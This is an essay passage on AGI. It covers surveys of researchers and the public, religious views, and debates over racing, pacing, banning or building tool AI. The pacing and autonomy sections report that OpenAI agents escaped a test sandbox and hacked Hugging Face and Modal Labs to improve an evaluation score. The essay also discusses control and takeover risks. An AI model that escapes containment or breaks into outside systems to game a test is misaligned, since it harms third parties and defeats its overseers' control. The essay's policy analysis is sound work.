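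The scaling question is also ambiguous because "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. By early 2025 OpenAI had models that spent extra computing time working through a problem before answering. TechSpot treats this as an alternative to scaling, but it could equally count as another kind of scaling. Two researchers with the same expectations might therefore have given opposite answers. The respondents also answered before the mathematical results of 2026. Rossi told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that models able to solve Olympiad problems still failed at arithmetic that schoolchildren could do, but this complaint now sounds dated.

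### How many people answered?

Gizmodo is probably wrong to describe the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning, 36% on hype and 31% on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people.

A random sample of 150 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt. Self-selection is the bigger worry, because specialists, though they know their subject, also have reasons to think it matters. For example, The Decoder reports that over 60% of researchers think human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That is about 160 people, from a group in which 79% said that reasoning was relevant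 to their own research.

The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, gives some support to the charge that researchers choose goals for the wrong reasons. Of those who answered, 79% disagreed that the perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 74% said hype drives the direction of research. But the 74% were answering a question about *in what way* the mismatch was hindering research, which presumes that it was. Henry Kautz, a panel member who chaired another chapter, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists instead underestimate the best systems, because perception lags a year or two behind the technology.

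### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on a much larger group. They invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. Because 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, this survey also provides little evidence about the people who build the largest models.

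When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed and 24% disagreed. This is compatible with AAAI's 76%, since a researcher can expect AGI to arrive eventually by some method other than scaling. Agreement also doesn't imply support, since people can dread something they think is inevitable. Most respondents said industry has too much influence over the field's priorities. Together with AAAI's result on public ownership, this suggests that many academics are more uneasy about who is pursuing AGI than about the pursuit itself.

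O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents to name their single greatest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. The paper concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. This conclusion is stronger than the answers support. Respondents may worry most about the harm they consider most likely or closest, and another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. The conclusion also fits poorly with a survey in which half the respondents called AGI inevitable.

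Researchers give a different impression when asked for a probability. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power within 100 years was 14.4%. The median was 5%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and conceal how uncertain they are. That criticism is reasonable, but asking people for their single greatest worry can't replace asking for a probability. A researcher could put the risk of extinction at 5%, think that alarmingly high, and still name misinformation as their greatest worry.

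The London team collected its answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, before the release of any model discussed here except GPT-4, so opinion may well have changed since. Stanford University's AI100 project, which publishes an assessment of AI about every five years, said in its first report in 2016 that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, summarises the third report, from November 2026, as describing a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

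### What the public thinks

Members of the public are less hopeful about AI than researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics:

| | AI researchers (worldwide, 2024) | British public (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could have no positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

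The two groups worried about similar things, however. Both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list of possible harms. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that both researchers and the public also wanted more regulation.

None of that shows whether people want AGI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, came closer to that question in a poll of 2,000 American adults published in October 2025. In the poll, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute commissioned the poll and, in the same month, released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so it had an interest in the outcome.

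The 64% combines people who would welcome superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would never accept it. Still, most of the public in this poll wanted development to wait for proof of safety, while most of AAAI's respondents rejected a similar condition. Part of the gap may come from the wording. AAAI asked about halting research and the institute asked about developing a superhuman system, so a person could consistently support the research but oppose the system.

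Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI have also found unease. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026) that 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026).

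Most of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 3% of researchers in the London survey could come from the question format. Quinnipiac's pollsters named a threat and counted even moderate concern, while O'Donovan and colleagues accepted only one worry per person and didn't suggest any. Neither the AP-NORC nor the Quinnipiac question was about whether anyone should build AGI. People who think AI is moving too fast may want companies to slow down, to stop at some point, or only to keep chatbots out of schools.

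### Religious views

Religious leaders have asked whether "intelligence" is the right word for what the companies are building, a question the surveys leave out. In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. It describes AGI as a single system that could work across all cognitive domains, and mentions that some people expect superintelligence to follow.

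The Vatican objects mainly to judging intelligence by performance. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, lives among other people and seeks the truth. It therefore considers AI a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about bodies and social life on scientific grounds. But the Vatican's argument doesn't rule out a machine that meets OpenAI's definition of AGI.

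*Antiqua et Nova* warns that people may look to AI for the meaning and fulfilment they should seek in God, which it treats as a form of idolatry. In a passage on weapons, it also says the possible threat to humanity's survival deserves serious attention. It does not call for a ban on AGI. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, went further and signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

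Within days of his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had addressed the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. That November he told a gathering of AI developers that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. Both times he was concerned with how AI affects people and what its makers owe them, rather than with whether a machine could equal a human being.

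In May 2025 the American evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in support of rapidly developing AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems. But they opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

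## Should anyone try to build AGI, and what could be built instead?

Moore and Rodriguez wanted tools that cure diseases but not autonomous machines smarter than people. Among others who think AGI is possible, some want companies to build it as fast as they can, some want them to build it slowly, some want governments to forbid it, and some would build a different kind of AI. They disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose control of a very capable system and about whether a rival would overtake anyone who held back.

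### Build it fast

Accelerationists argue that delaying AI will lead to avoidable deaths and less wealth. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He also regards technology as the only lasting source of economic growth.

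Effective accelerationism, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022, adds a claim from physics. Its founders argue that matter tends towards forms that capture and use more energy, that life and intelligence are examples, and that people should help the process along. Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't follow that people should help, because they can have good reason to resist a natural tendency, as they do when they paint iron bridges to prevent rust.

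Andreessen's argument is more serious, and it can be roughly quantified. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the world's population. If AGI might also kill everyone, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the chance is 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of researchers, the year would have to remove about 15% of that risk. Counting future generations makes waiting look far better, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The argument for speed therefore holds only if the risk is very low or there is reason to think that extra time wouldn't reduce it.

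Another argument for speed is that a rival will build AGI anyway. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, criticised this idea in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They think the plan assumes that China would accept a lasting American monopoly on superintelligence, but that China would be more likely to spy on the project, sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and recommend relying on it for deterrence, while keeping advanced chips and dangerous models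 away from terrorists.

Deterrence of this kind may be unstable. A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but a government can't easily tell how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence, so it might strike too early or too late. This problem weakens the authors' plan but strengthens their case against a national race, since a race is more dangerous if the standoff it creates is unstable.

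### Is China racing?

A crash programme makes most sense if China has one too, and the journalist Garrison Lovely objected at the time that the commission hadn't shown this. China's main published policy, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is about adoption. It calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no target for AGI. The plan treats AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a technology whose value depends on how widely people use it. In April 2023 the Politburo did ask officials to pay attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

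Some Chinese companies are much more explicit about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's destination. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it the company's primary objective in February 2025 and was talking about superintelligence by September. Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 he urged the government to treat AGI like the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. But Zhu doubts that large language models will lead to AGI, and wants to build agents that learn from little data and have values of their own.

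Several Chinese organisations are pursuing AGI, although the government's stated priority is to spread existing AI. Secret programmes are possible, and the government could change its mind. But even without a national AGI goal, Chinese competition can limit how long American companies can wait. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Chinese companies could close a gap of that size for ordinary commercial reasons.

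### Build it slowly

Amodei uses the argument about rivals to reject a pause, but not to justify going as fast as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

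Support for pacing AI development grew after a security failure at OpenAI. The company disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

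A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if it becomes necessary. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they weren't asking for a slowdown yet.

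They turned to the government because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. But competitors might break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back their products, and any of them can abandon the agreement.

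The same weakness affects the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

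Amodei's November plan would make pacing compulsory for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, the law would have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and not only before release.
- The government or licensed outside testers would test models, with the power to block training as well as releases.
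- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

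Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly weak. He compares the AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop rather than slow down. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. In that case, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total, and the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

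Whether even 18 months would be enough depends on what the safety problems are like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risks very small. If controlling superintelligence requires a scientific breakthrough, nobody can schedule that breakthrough. Amodei's capability thresholds deal with this better than his waiting period, because they would hold a model back until safety had improved, however long that took. But regulators would need a way to measure safety.

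Altman and Brockman also propose thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's plan. They think people must keep building smarter AI, but within agreed limits relative to human ability. Constantin reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

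Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A model that gives the correct next word a geometric average probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is an odd way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than humans did. A company can also train a model to act more effectively without improving its predictions. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

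David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while makers of small custom models can't. Amodei's rules would exempt those small models. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Companies seeking protection don't usually ask for these things. Sacks's argument is stronger for companies just behind the leaders, which would take on the costs just as they became serious competitors. Exempting small models also carries a risk, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

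Others distrust the companies without objecting to regulation. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's call for a pause in June came days after it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asks why the head of the company that is winning should set the pace. These concerns are a good reason for someone else to choose the thresholds and appoint the evaluators, but not for having no thresholds. Some people who want rapid progress may even welcome them. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that developing AI slowly makes progress smoother, and therefore faster overall.

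### Do not build it

People who favour a ban doubt that even careful companies can make superintelligence safe with anything like current knowledge. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories would lift the ban only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, as a signatory.

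The statement covers superintelligence but not AGI, so it would in principle permit a machine that only matched people. It also doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or which country's public has to agree. The safety condition may be hard to meet as well, because scientists might be unable to agree that superintelligence is controllable until they have studied systems close to it, and a strict ban would stop anyone from building those.

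In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain why they think a ban is necessary and how governments could enforce it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for many years. Developers train an AI system rather than writing its goals as code they can inspect and correct, and they can't say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Companies have also failed at easier problems, such as stopping users from persuading models to ignore their safeguards. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that people might not get a second attempt.

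They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models. Governments would track AI chips from the factory and ban groups of more than 16 top-end chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

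Chips are easier to control than ideas, because few companies make them, training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and inspectors can count them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that kept its computing power within a fixed limit could, after two years, do what would have taken eight times as much at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, though inspectors may find no trace of a new training method.

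Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They estimate that without a treaty, an American halt might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years.

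The difficulty of enforcement is an argument against pacing as well as against a ban. Amodei's law would bind only companies that American regulators can reach. Slowing down the whole world, as he also wants, would require China's cooperation and probably much of the same inspection as a ban. The advantage of pacing is that a government can start at home and still get some benefit.

### Build something else

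Forgoing AGI would mean giving up less if a different kind of AI could provide most of the benefits. In "Keep the Future Human" (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reads "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence". He thinks the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but does only one thing and takes no actions, while a self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive.

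Tool AI avoids the dangerous combination by lacking at least one of the three properties. Max Tegmark, another founder of the institute, argued in "The Hopium Wars" (2024) that countries could compete to build such tools and get most of what they want from AI, but nobody would win a race to build a system that nobody could control. Aguirre doesn't expect companies to choose tools voluntarily. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

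Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose keeping AGI's generality and intelligence but removing its agency. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), they describe a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it but has no goals of its own. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, which may include their motives. A Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. If someone writes that a drug works, for example, the explanation may be that it does or that the writer sells it.

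The system would keep many theories in play and weight each by its probability given the data. To judge a proposed action, it would calculate

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum covers all the theories. Suppose that one theory has a probability of 90% and implies that an action is harmless, while another has 10% and implies an even chance of disaster. A system that relied on its best theory would approve the action. A Scientist AI would report a 5% chance of disaster, and could block the action if the permitted limit were 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it in this way as a guardrail for other companies' agents, as well as for research. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

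No computer can consider every theory, so the system would have to approximate the sum, and its errors might matter most in unfamiliar situations, where people would most need it. It's also fairly easy to turn a system that answers questions well into an agent. A user could ask which action would best achieve some aim, have software take that action, report the result and ask again. So a Scientist AI would be safe only if its owners controlled how people used it.

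Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, focus on existing AI products. In "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" (2025), they rank systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which function to run, and then whether to continue to another step. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code without limits that people set beforehand. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each transfer of control, and they would stop short of full autonomy. Unlike a general agent, the systems they accept leave some decisions to people. To show why this matters, they cite a 1980 incident in which American warning systems falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake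 by checking other sources.

Their argument doesn't depend on the agent being superintelligent or having aims of its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 while trying to do well on a test their developers had set.

One objection to all these proposals is that users want agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that a business that uses agents will be faster and cheaper, because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. He added that agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to try and learn from the results. Sales since then support the point about demand. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude Code, its programming agent, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within six months of general release.

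But people can want agents without wanting full autonomy. A programmer may be happy to hand over a day's work and still want to approve anything that deletes data or spends money. Some tools also do well without acting at all. Millions of researchers have used AlphaFold, and its developers shared a Nobel Prize for it. Market demand is also a poor measure of safety, because buyers don't pay for the harm their agents do to others, as when agents attacked Hugging Face.

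Branwen's argument is therefore convincing as a prediction of what companies will sell if nobody stops them, but it doesn't show that they should be allowed to. It matters most for Aguirre and Tegmark's proposal, because their tools would have to replace general agents. That would require limits that governments can enforce, which would raise many of the same difficulties as a ban. Bengio's guardrail could be sold alongside agents, and a bank or hospital might pay for one even without a treaty if it blocked few harmless actions and cost less than the mistakes it prevented.
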